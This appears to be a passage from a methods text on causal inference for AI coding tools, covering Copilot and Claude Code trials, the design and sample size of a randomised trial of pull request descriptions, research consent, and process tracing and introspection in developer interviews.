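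The share of compliers equals the difference in use between the two groups, so dividing by that difference gives the complier effect, as in the calculation for the suspension of Fable 5. The division magnifies the error along with the estimate. Suppose using an agent raises output by 20%, and the trial is large enough to measure the difference between the groups to within 10 percentage points either way:

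| Difference in use between groups | Expected intention-to-treat effect | Margin of error | Margin of error for the complier effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 20% | ±10 | ±10 |
| 50 points | 10% | ±10 | ±20 |
| 10 points | 2% | ±10 | ±100 |

With the margin of error in the last row, the researchers could not distinguish a tool that doubles output from one that does nothing. Reducing that margin to ±10 would take about 100 times as many people, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The true margin in that row is slightly wider than the table shows, because the difference in use is also estimated with error.

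### Three company trials of Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt the tool. At the time it was an autocomplete tool, so the results describe an earlier form of Copilot.

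Microsoft randomised 616 developers individually and 1,130 in teams that averaged about six people. It told the treated group about Copilot by email, and only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. By April so many people in the control group wanted Copilot that Microsoft ended the trial early and gave everyone access. In January 2024, 75.6% of the original treatment group and 64.0% of the control group had adopted it, a difference of 11.6 points.

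In the code review results, being assigned to the treatment group raised the share of reviewers who approved a pull request by 3.8% of its earlier average, with a standard error of 1.2. Converting that into an effect of adoption gave a less precise estimate of 24.0%, with a standard error of 11.5. Cui and colleagues therefore preferred a method that gives more weight to weeks in which the two groups' adoption differed most, which gave 9.9% with a standard error of 3.3. If Copilot's effect changed over time, this more precise estimate mostly reflects months like March 2023, when the difference in adoption was large.

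For the number of pull requests, they compared these estimates with difference-in-differences estimates, which use the timing of each developer's own adoption. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Company | Developers assigned | Effect of adoption, from random assignment | Effect of adoption, from difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27.4% (12.9) | +7.6% (2.5) |
| Accenture | 320 | +17.9% (18.7) | +52.7% (9.5) |
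| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | +54.0% (42.6) | +1.7% (2.5) |
| Combined | | +26.1% (10.3) | +6.2% (1.7) |

The combined estimate is 26.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. It weights each company's result by its precision, so Microsoft accounts for about 64% of the estimate and the manufacturer for only 6%, even though the manufacturer had the most developers. The manufacturer invited everyone within about six weeks, which left little time to compare developers with and without access.

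The difference-in-differences estimates in the last column are far more precise than the trial estimates, but they can still be confounded. They were much lower than the randomised estimate at Microsoft and much higher at Accenture, so a simple rule such as "observational estimates are too high" wouldn't correct them. Part of each gap could be due to chance, because the trial estimates are imprecise. The trials also estimate the effect only on developers whom the offer persuaded to adopt the tool, whereas difference-in-differences estimates the effect on everyone who adopted it.

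Cui and colleagues also dropped 16 Microsoft developers who had changed organisations. This would bias the comparison if Copilot had influenced who moved, though 16 people out of more than 1,500 can't matter much. Attrition was far more serious in another trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Because there were no data on who had used Copilot, the estimate for that trial relied on a cautious guess about adoption. It showed a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including that trial would lower the combined estimate from 26.1% to 21.3%.

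### Social scientists with and without coding agents

The survey in which users of coding agents posted about 75% more working papers was the first stage of a trial, whose results came out in December 2026. Together, the survey and the trial show how much an association can differ from the effect of the trial's offer.

In the survey, which Anthropic published in May 2026, regular users of agents had also started about 10% more empirical projects than other researchers, but it was not clear that they had submitted more papers to journals. These comparisons don't adjust for the type of university. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use agents, and they may well publish more whether or not they use them.

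Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which the team recruited researchers who had not yet adopted a coding agent and randomly gave 400 of them access to Claude Code. According to MIT's recruitment notice, access lasted two months, and participants who didn't get it would be paid instead. The payment was sensible because people who get nothing from a study have little reason to keep answering its surveys.

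| | Survey | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Regular agent users with other researchers | Researchers given access with a control group |
| People | Users and non-users | Only people who had not adopted an agent |
| Period | Six months before February–March 2026 | Six months from March 2026 |
| Empirical projects started | About 10% more | 14% more |
| Working papers posted | About 75% more | No more |
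| New papers submitted to journals | No clear difference | No more |

The figures for projects estimate different quantities, although they are similar in size. The 10% is an association among people who chose for themselves whether to use an agent, whereas the 14% is an intention-to-treat effect of two months' free access on people who had not chosen to use one.

It is also hard to say how much of the 14% came from using AI more, because the groups' use of AI differed so little. In the group with access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The shares were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for checking whether results were robust. With 400 respondents in each group, the 9-point difference for data cleaning would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

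Dividing 14% by 0.09 doesn't give a valid estimate of the effect of using AI, because the offer could change how people worked even if they would have used AI anyway. For example, someone who would have used a chatbot for data cleaning could use Claude Code instead, and she would count as an AI user in either group. The offer may also have encouraged people to start a project just to try the tool. The division would imply that the extra AI users started about 156% more projects, which is hard to believe. Some of the 14% may be chance.

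The difference in papers is larger, at 75%, and more informative. The survey came only about two months after a burst of discussion about Claude Code, so many users may have started using agents recently and done much of the previous six months' work without them. If so, agents can't have caused much of the difference. The trial fits this explanation, because researchers randomly given access did not post more papers.

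But it doesn't show that agents had no effect on the people in the survey. Early adopters may gain more than researchers who had held back, as in the invented example where users gained 0.5 papers and non-users would have gained 0.2. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, particularly with only two months of free access. The share of surveyed researchers who regularly used agents also rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. If people in the control group were among the new users, the comparison would understate the effect of agents.

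Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted agents. They produced more research than the non-adopters, and an AI grader rated their work higher in quality, but they had not been randomly assigned to use agents. To measure the effect on such people, researchers would have to persuade a random half of them to stop using agents for several months, and METR's experience with developers suggests that many would refuse.

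## Designing a trial to test a predictive finding

Description length was one of the strongest predictors of merging in Pansuriya and colleagues' random forest model, and both description length and title length ranked above most measures of the size of the change. They call such features predictive signals, not causal explanations. A trial could test whether a fuller description makes maintainers more likely to merge the same code. It would avoid METR's recruitment problem, because an agent would write the code in both groups and no developer would have to give up AI.

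### The treatment and the comparison

We have to specify what the treatment's longer description says, and we can look to older data for ideas. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) examined about 80,000 pull requests from 2019 or earlier, before coding agents. They recorded which recommended elements each description contained and adjusted for features such as the size of the change and the contributor's earlier contact with the reviewer.

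| Element of the description | Odds ratio for merging | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a particular kind of feedback | 1.72 | Yes |
| Explanation of the code changes | 1.21 | Yes |
| Purpose of the change | 1.01 | No |
| Explanation of the tests | 1.01 | No |

These findings are still associations. For example, a contributor who asks for a particular kind of feedback may already have agreed on the change with the maintainers. Stating the purpose had no visible association with merging, but developers surveyed in the same study considered it important in most pull requests.

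In our trial, the agent finishes the code, then writes its usual description and a second one that must state the purpose of the change, explain what the agent changed, and list the tests it ran with their results. A coin flip decides which description the maintainers see. Because the agent writes both descriptions before the coin flip, the treatment can't affect the code, and the researchers can check that both are accurate. As in the earlier question about Codex, only pull requests whose usual description is under 50 words are eligible.

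Within each project, the researchers randomly choose two of every four consecutive eligible pull requests to get the structured description, so a project that merges almost everything contributes equally to both groups. If a developer later edits a description, the pull request stays in its original group.

This design tests the descriptions as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of their length. Adding a third group with long but uninformative descriptions could separate the two, but it would waste maintainers' time. That comparison is better suited to a laboratory study with paid reviewers.

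### Eligibility and outcomes

Many agentic pull requests are unsuitable for the trial because nobody reads them closely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in AIDev got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Half of the Codex pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied reached a final decision within 0.02 hours (about a minute), which leaves little time for a better description to affect the outcome.

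The researchers should therefore choose projects whose rules require approval from someone other than the submitter. They shouldn't choose pull requests based on whether they were reviewed, because a pull request's description may affect whether it gets reviewed.

The main outcome is whether maintainers merge the pull request within 30 days. Reviewing time also matters, because a longer description takes time to read but may save questions later. Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer descriptions were associated with slower reviews. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial inside a company in which AI-written patches, shown to reviewers to help them, made reviews take longer. Engineers' comments suggested that reviewers felt obliged to check the patches. The slowdown disappeared when the company collapsed the patches so that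 reviewers saw them only on request.

The trial should measure the time to any decision, not only the time to a merge, because the description may change which pull requests get merged.

The third outcome is whether the project later reverts (undoes) the change. A persuasive description might lead maintainers to accept bad code, as in these invented results:

| | Usual description | Structured description |
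|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Merged within 30 days | 875 (70%) | 938 (75%) |
| Reverted within the next 90 days | 35 | 98 |
| Merged and still in place | 840 (67%) | 840 (67%) |

The structured description adds 63 merges but also 63 reverts. The last row is a share of all pull requests, not only merged ones.

Reverts can't show whether maintainers rejected good code. An experiment planned in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) could help. Developers will review agents' changes, seeing either the changed lines alone or those lines plus the original prompt, a short rationale, or the full record of the agent's session. Treude and Baltes will measure defects found, false alarms, time taken and whether each decision to accept was correct. The results could show whether an explanation helps reviewers judge the code or only persuades them.

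### Sample size

The number of pull requests a trial needs depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose maintainers merge 70% of pull requests with the usual description, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75%. They use a 5% significance level, so if descriptions had no effect, they would wrongly find a difference in 5% of such trials. They also want 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real.

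With n pull requests in each group and merge rates of p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would put the estimate below the line half the time. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away from zero. Setting the 5-point effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

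n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The trial therefore needs about 1,250 pull requests in each group. Detecting a rise of only 2.5 points, from 70% to 72.5%, would take about 5,100 per group.

The effect may be smaller than 5 points. The odds ratio of 1.21 for explaining the code changes would raise a merge rate of 70% to about 73.8%, and detecting that would take about 2,200 pull requests per group. The eligibility rule also affects the sample size. If submitters merged half of the pull requests themselves, whatever the description said, a rise from 70% to 75% among the rest would become a rise from 85% to 87.5% overall, and the trial would need nearly 3,000 per group.

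### What would count against an effect

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that descriptions have no effect, because the trial may have been too small. With 1,250 pull requests per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.6 points either side of the estimate. Before the trial begins, the researchers can commit to this reading of the result:

| Estimated change in merging | Confidence interval | Conclusion |
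|---|---|---|
| Above +3.6 points | Excludes zero | Structured descriptions increase merging |
| +1.4 to +3.6 points | Includes both zero and +5 | Undecided |
| −3.6 to +1.4 points | Includes zero but not +5 | Evidence against an effect as large as 5 points |
| Below −3.6 points | Excludes zero | Structured descriptions reduce merging |

If the true effect were zero, the trial would rule out a 5-point rise about 78% of the time. After such a result, description length might still predict merging, but these maintainers could stop expecting a gain that large from this kind of description.

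Preregistration means publishing the plan, including the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it, before seeing the results. Otherwise researchers could test merging, reviewing time and reverts, then emphasise whichever looked best. With three independent outcomes and no true effects, there is a 14% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

The rule also has to be strict enough that the hypothesis can fail. *VeeReview* (2026), a comparison of agents' and people's pull requests, preregistered the hypothesis that agents more often than people build something without the matching check, such as a unit test. The researchers would reject it only if no type of check showed a difference. If a study tested five types separately at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one difference 23% of the time. The researchers did promise to report a result in the opposite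 direction, and they documented their departures from the plan.

Blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is in which group, is only partly possible. Maintainers have to see the description, but they don't have to know which version the researchers expect to do better. Whoever classifies the reverts can work without seeing the descriptions, and the analyst can know the groups only as A and B until the analysis is final.

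### When pull requests compete for attention

Suppose a project gets 40 pull requests a month and its maintainers have time to review and merge 28. Half of the 40 have structured descriptions, and the maintainers tend to start with those because they are easier to follow. They merge 15 of the 20 with structured descriptions and 13 of the other 20. The merge rates differ by 10 percentage points, but if all 40 had structured descriptions, the maintainers would still merge only 28.

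The same problem may have affected Microsoft's trial of Nudge, a service that reminds people about overdue pull requests. In *Nudge*, Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues (2020) used a model to predict how long each pull request should take. They randomly divided the overdue ones in 147 repositories into three groups. The basic version sent a reminder once the predicted time had passed. The full version also waited if someone had recently worked on the pull request, and it addressed the reminder to whoever was causing the delay.

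| Group | Pull requests | Average hours from opening to closing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197.2 | – |
| Basic version | 4,117 | 112.6 | 43% |
| Full version | 4,383 | 77.7 | 61% |

The paper's abstract reports a 60% reduction for 8,500 pull requests, but the 60% figure applies only to the full version. The 8,500 pull requests include both reminder groups, which together averaged 94.6 hours, a reduction of 52%.

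Maddila and colleagues acknowledge that a reminder doesn't reduce the amount of work, so other work has to wait. If some of the delayed work was in the group without reminders, the trial overstates how much time Microsoft would save by sending reminders for every overdue pull request. The company later extended Nudge to 8,000 repositories, but without a control group, so those data can't be used to measure any overstatement. Pull requests also count as closed if they are abandoned. The researchers left any effect on the quality of reviews to future work.

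Randomising whole projects avoids this competition, because every eligible pull request in a project gets the same kind of description. As with randomising teams, it requires a larger sample. With 20 pull requests per project and a within-project correlation of 0.1, the formula for teams gives:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

1,250 × 2.9 ≈ 3,600 pull requests per group

That means about 180 projects in each group. Collecting more pull requests from each project helps little. With 100 from each, the trial would still need about 136 projects per group, and it would need at least 125 however many pull requests were collected.

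Another option is to randomise the share of each project's pull requests that get a structured description, for example a quarter in some projects and three-quarters in others. If pull requests with the usual description do worse where the share is higher, reviewers are probably shifting attention from them to the structured ones. This comparison also needs many projects.

### Testing two features at once

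Requests for a particular kind of feedback had the strongest association with merging in the older data, so the researchers may want to test them too. In a factorial trial, they randomise both features independently, which creates four groups. With 625 pull requests in each, the merge rates might be:

| | No feedback request | Feedback request |
|---|---|---|
| Usual description | 70% | 74% |
| Structured description | 73% | 81% |

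The structured description raises the merge rate by 3 points without a feedback request and by 7 points with one, an average of 5. The feedback request raises it by 4 points without the structured description and by 8 points with it, an average of 6. Each average uses all 2,500 pull requests, so the researchers can test two features with the sample they needed for one.

The 4-point difference between 3 and 7 is called an interaction. Its standard error is about twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many pull requests as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the interaction is real, the 5-point average also depends on the trial's even split, and in a project where nobody requests particular feedback, the expected effect would be 3 points.

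### Identical code with different labels

Reviewers may also react to whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and surveys can't isolate this reaction. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about both human- and AI-authored pull requests. But the pull requests reviewers had in mind may have differed in quality and risk, and the question about human work always came first.

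A label experiment solves this by showing reviewers identical code with randomly assigned information about its author. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a factorial experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. The researchers randomly matched the code to four invented authors. Two were junior and two were senior, and one in each pair was described as having used AI.

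On a scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation, the AI label changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). The senior title raised them by 0.178 and ratings of the code itself by 0.148. Neither label affected the number of comments reviewers left.

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which reviewers rated engineers' competence 9% lower when they believed the engineers had used AI, although the code was identical. That penalty would be about −0.28 on Butler and colleagues' scale, well outside their interval. Butler and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI explains the difference, since 97.8% of their participants used AI to generate code, while the earlier penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted it. This is plausible, but nobody randomised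 which reviewers had adopted AI.

Some participants may also have missed the AI label, which was one sentence in the message accompanying the code. Butler and colleagues didn't ask whether people had noticed it. In the optional written feedback, reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about code with the label and in 7 of 236 about code without it, so at least some noticed the label. If only half did, the interval would allow a penalty of up to 0.26 among those who noticed. The study wasn't preregistered, and it measured ratings, not decisions to merge. The label described a person who had used AI to help, so the result may not apply to pull requests written entirely by agents.

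An experiment like this can help explain an association in real records. In more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of strong pushback from reviewers than junior ones. This may be because senior engineers write better code or because reviewers defer to them. Butler and colleagues estimate that the reaction to the title could account for roughly a third of the gap. They offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two studies measured different outcomes at different companies.

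### Designs for other features

Other predictors of merging need different designs:

| Feature | What chance decides | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the pull request | Whether a finished change goes in whole or as several smaller pull requests | Whole change merged, and total reviewing time |
| Included tests | Whether the agent gets an instruction to write tests | Change merged without later bugs |
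| Independent review | Whether a low-risk change needs a second person's approval | Later bugs and reverts, and delay |
| Choice of agent | Which agent's solution the maintainers receive | Change merged and still in place |

A trial of pull request size has to use the whole change as its unit of analysis. Suppose maintainers would merge 80% of large changes submitted whole. If developers split each change into three parts and maintainers merge 90% of the parts, the merge rate per pull request rises. But if the three decisions are independent, maintainers will merge all three parts for only 73% of the changes (0.9³).

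Instructing an agent to write tests may help because the agent finds and fixes bugs while writing them, or because reviewers trust the same code more when it comes with tests. The design in the table measures the combined effect. To isolate the reviewers' reaction, researchers could show paid reviewers identical code with and without its tests.

A trial of independent review can't use merging as its main outcome, because requiring a second person's approval delays merging by design. It should instead test whether the extra review prevents enough bugs to justify the delay. Projects could limit the trial to changes they already allow people to merge without a second person's approval.

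Trials that compare agents have an unusual advantage because researchers can give two agents the same issue, with the same version of the code, instructions, tools and time limit. Resetting the project before the second agent begins removes every trace of the first attempt. For outcomes that automated tests can measure, this comes close to observing both potential outcomes for the same task.

Agents can produce different solutions on different runs, so each should attempt an issue several times. But the trial still needs a wide range of issues. Suppose an agent attempts 20 issues ten times each, and results on the same issue have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation multiplies the variance of the agent's estimated success rate by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, compared with 200 independent runs. The 200 runs therefore estimate its success rate on issues in general about as precisely as 200 / 5.5 ≈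 36 runs on separate issues would.

Once a maintainer has reviewed one agent's solution, she knows more about the problem and will judge a second solution differently. If she has merged the first, she no longer needs another. The researchers should therefore give her only one solution, chosen by a coin flip. They can tell her that an AI agent wrote the code but not which one, so that the agent's reputation doesn't affect her decision.

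### Consent and maintainers' time

All these trials involve people who may not have agreed to take part. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty patches (proposed code changes) to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers used false identities, according to the official timeline quoted by Pavel Machek (2021) on the kernel's mailing list. They called the patches "hypocrite commits" and wrote a paper about them.

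The university's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) mentions three incorrect patches. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches into kernel*, none of the deliberately faulty code reached the main version of the kernel. But the experiment cast doubt on the university's other contributions, and the kernel's advisory board had to arrange a new review of 435 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for this work. In a statement of 9 May 2021, the university apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed".

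Another LWN reader thought it excessive to compare this "rather trivial timewasting" with medical experiments done without consent. The harm was certainly of a different kind, but the researchers imposed it on people who had no chance to refuse, and their small experiment created work for dozens of developers.

The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now allow anyone to study its public records but require explicit agreement and full disclosure for active research on developers' behaviour. Under the guidelines, sending patches to developers counts as interacting with them. Our trial would use honest descriptions of useful code, but it would still be an experiment on maintainers' decisions, so they would have to agree to it first.

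*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) inflated the download counts of Python packages without asking the maintainers. It argued that the potential harm was small and that asking everyone beforehand would have destroyed the study's realism, though it accepted that finding no effect did not remove the ethical concern. The argument about realism is weaker for a trial of descriptions, because maintainers can agree to receive two kinds of description at random and still make real decisions about real code. Asking for consent has a scientific drawback, since the projects that agree may be unusual and their maintainers may read every description more carefully than normal. It is reasonable to accept that drawback to respect maintainers' right to refuse.

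Many projects would also reject pull requests sent in bulk for an experiment. Treude and Baltes report that the Ghostty terminal project automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for. The Rust programming language project accepts AI-generated changes only if contributors disclose them and arrange them in advance. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) recommends that researchers who send automated messages to open-source contributors offer a way to opt out, limit how many they send, and say that the messages are automated.

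The trial can avoid most of the burden on maintainers by using only pull requests that developers would have submitted anyway. If a structured description takes an extra minute to read and each has one reader, 1,250 of them would add about 21 hours of work for maintainers. Creating 2,500 new pull requests for the trial, at half an hour of reviewing each, would add 1,250 hours.

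## What interviews with developers can establish

A trial of pull request descriptions could estimate how much a structured description changes the merge rate, but it wouldn't show why a maintainer closed a particular pull request. Public records often don't show this either. Peralta and colleagues give the example of a Copilot pull request to the project dotnet/aspire. Maintainers closed it without merging it or giving an explicit reason, after a long discussion, several commits and runs of the automated checks. Interviewers could ask the maintainers why, but researchers disagree about whether such answers can be evidence of a cause.

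### Can one case show a cause?

In a 1990 guide to research on higher education, Light, Singer and Willett wrote, "To establish a causal link, you must conduct an experiment." A causal effect is a difference between two outcomes, and an interview about one decision covers only the outcome that occurred.

Maxwell quotes this view in *Demonstrating Causation in Mixed Methods Research* but rejects it. He contrasts variance theory, which treats causation as a consistent relationship between variables, with process theory, which treats it as a process by which some events influence others. According to *Producing locally causal explanations in qualitative research* (Land, 2024), Maxwell concludes that researchers can establish a cause in a single case by identifying the process that led to the outcome in that context.

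If an agent submits a change of 1,200 lines in 40 files and the maintainer closes it half an hour later without comment, we can't tell from the record whether she closed it because it was so large.

On the experimental view, the question is whether the reviewer would have merged a smaller version of the pull request. She never saw one, so she can only guess. A researcher would have to compare large and small pull requests, ideally after assigning the size at random.

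On Maxwell's view, the researcher can find out what happened in that half hour. Suppose the maintainer read three of the 40 files, messaged a colleague that she couldn't check the rest before the next release, and then closed the pull request. The message and its timestamp confirm her account. These steps connect the size of the change to her decision, and the researcher can show that they took place without examining any other pull request.

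But the steps don't show that she would have merged a smaller version. She might have closed a version of any size because the project had already decided against the feature. To rule this out, the researcher has to compare this case with how she treats small changes of the same kind. Mahoney (2012) accepts this in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, describing the method as combining observations from one case with existing generalisations. The experimental view is therefore right that a comparison is needed, but it doesn't have to come from a new experiment.

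A trial, by contrast, can measure the average effect of splitting large changes but can't determine exactly how likely it is that size decided a given rejection. Suppose maintainers merge 60% of large changes submitted whole and 70% of those that developers split up. Of every 100 submitted whole, they reject 40. If splitting never causes a rejection, it would get exactly 10 of those 40 merged, so there is a 25% chance that size decided any given rejection. But splitting might get all 40 merged and cause 30 of the other 60 to be rejected, which would also give a merge rate of 70%. The trial's results are therefore consistent with any chance between 25% and 100%, and a larger trial wouldn't narrow this range. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) makes the general point that Holland's fundamental problem isn't about how many cases a researcher has.

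The two views also suit different questions. Mahoney and Goertz call them "effects of causes" (what does splitting changes do, on average?) and "causes of effects" (why did the maintainer close this change?). A project considering a size limit needs to answer the first question, and answering the second can help it find out what the limit might need to fix.

### Four tests for an explanation

Process tracing means testing a causal explanation of a single case against evidence of the steps it implies. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave the tests colourful names, based on how much a researcher learns from finding the evidence or from failing to find it. Here they are for the explanation that the maintainer closed the pull request because of its size:

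| Test | Evidence | If it is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The change is larger than most that the project merges | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The maintainer knew how large the change was | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | She told a colleague beforehand that she was closing it because of its size | Confirmed | Still possible |
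| Doubly decisive | The developer resubmits the same code in small parts, and she merges them all | Confirmed, and rivals ruled out | Ruled out |

According to BetterEvaluation, which publishes guidance on evaluation methods, doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. The example in the table is also less decisive than it looks, because it is a small before-and-after comparison and something else may have changed. For instance, the release deadline may have passed by the time the smaller parts arrived, giving her more time to read them.

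Each test depends on a generalisation that could be wrong. For example, if maintainers sometimes give size as a polite excuse, the message to the colleague is only a strong straw in the wind, not a smoking gun.

### How far one answer should change our minds

Bayes's rule gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence. Suppose the researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 that size was the reason. In the interview, before anyone has mentioned size, the maintainer says that she stopped reading partway through. The researcher judges that she would say this with probability 0.8 if size was the reason and 0.3 if it wasn't, since she might also have stopped because she found a serious bug. The new probability is:

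(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

To see why, suppose there are 200 such rejections, 100 of them because of size. In 80 of those 100 cases and 30 of the other 100, the maintainer says she stopped reading. Size was therefore the reason in 80 of the 110 cases where she says this, or 73%.

If she had instead said that she read the whole change, the probability would have fallen to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35) ≈ 0.22. The result also depends on the starting probability. If size explains only a fifth of rejections in similar projects, the researcher should start at 0.2, and the interviewee's actual answer would raise the probability only to 0.4.

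The rule also quantifies Mahoney's argument that passing a hoop test counts for more when the evidence is unusual, though researchers often treat passing as almost worthless. Nearly every maintainer knows how large a change is. If this is true in 95% of the cases where size wasn't the reason, passing the test raises a probability of 0.5 only to 0.51. A harder test to pass is whether she left most of the files unopened. If that always happens when size is the reason but only 20% of the time otherwise, passing raises 0.5 to 0.83.

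Similarly, the absence of a smoking gun is stronger evidence against an explanation when we would expect to find one if the explanation were true. If maintainers put such a reason in writing in only 10% of the cases where it applies, its absence lowers the probability that it applies from 0.5 to 0.47. If the project requires a written reason, and maintainers comply 90% of the time, its absence lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.09.

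The weak point is the source of the 0.8 and the 0.3, because the result can depend heavily on such numbers. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives an invented example in which a researcher has twelve pieces of evidence about why a democracy broke down. Nine favour her explanation, including a secret memo, and three favour a rival. She judges the memo to be 50 times as probable under her explanation as under the rival, and each other piece to be five times as probable under the explanation it favours. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 156,250 to 1 for her explanation. A colleague who thinks the memo is only twice as probable, and the others 1.5 times as probable, gets odds of about 15 to 1 from the same evidence.

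López and colleagues suggest counting the pieces of evidence instead of judging their strength. They treat the twelve pieces as a sample from everything the researcher could have found. Her explanation implies that more than half of that pool favours it, and the rival explanation implies that no more than half does. Averaging over all the shares consistent with each explanation gives odds of about 21 to 1 in favour of hers. Fixing the rival's share at exactly half, the value that fits the evidence best, gives about 2.7 to 1. They would accept her explanation if the first figure is at least 20 and the second is above 1, so it just passes.

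Counting is a useful check, but interviews make it easy to inflate the count. If the researcher split every answer into two, she would count 18 pieces of evidence against 6, and the odds of 21 to 1 would become about 136 to 1 without any new information. A maintainer who gives the same reason three times has supplied one piece of evidence, and a colleague who only repeats what the maintainer told him adds none.

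### Do people know why they decided?

All this assumes that what people say about their decisions has some connection with how they made them. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that there is often very little connection. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

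They also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and most then solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that this hint had helped. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which other tests had shown to be useless as a hint. All of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

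Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an outsider would, by applying general theories about why people choose things. These explanations are therefore correct only when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible. For code review, this suggests that a maintainer is more likely to be right when she says that failing tests counted against a change than when she says that the author's name made no difference.

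People can reverse cause and effect when they explain their own judgments. In one study, students watched a teacher with a foreign accent behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent more irritating, but they said the accent had made them dislike him. Similarly, a reviewer who distrusts AI might find an agent's code ugly and sincerely say she rejected it because it was ugly. An interviewer would have trouble detecting this, but an experiment could detect it by putting different labels on identical code.

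Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their participants'. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a critique of the stockings study, argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and thought the last one felt best, without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

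In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found much better self-knowledge. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was at least 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films. A group of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

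Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, were worse than the participant at working out how much weight each attribute carried. This is hard to explain if people understand their own choices only as an outsider would. But the conditions favoured accurate self-reports, because the attributes were on the screen and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. A maintainer closing her twentieth pull request of the day has no such instruction. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it, including how introspective people considered themselves, so an interviewer can't identify the accurate maintainers by how insightful they seem.

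### The gap between perceived and measured speed

Estimates of how much time AI saves are especially doubtful, because developers have to compare the time their work took with the time it would have taken without AI, which they didn't observe. After METR's 2025 trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but AI had actually increased their time by 19%. Suppose a set of tasks would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. Developers who believed this was a 20% saving must have thought the tasks would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

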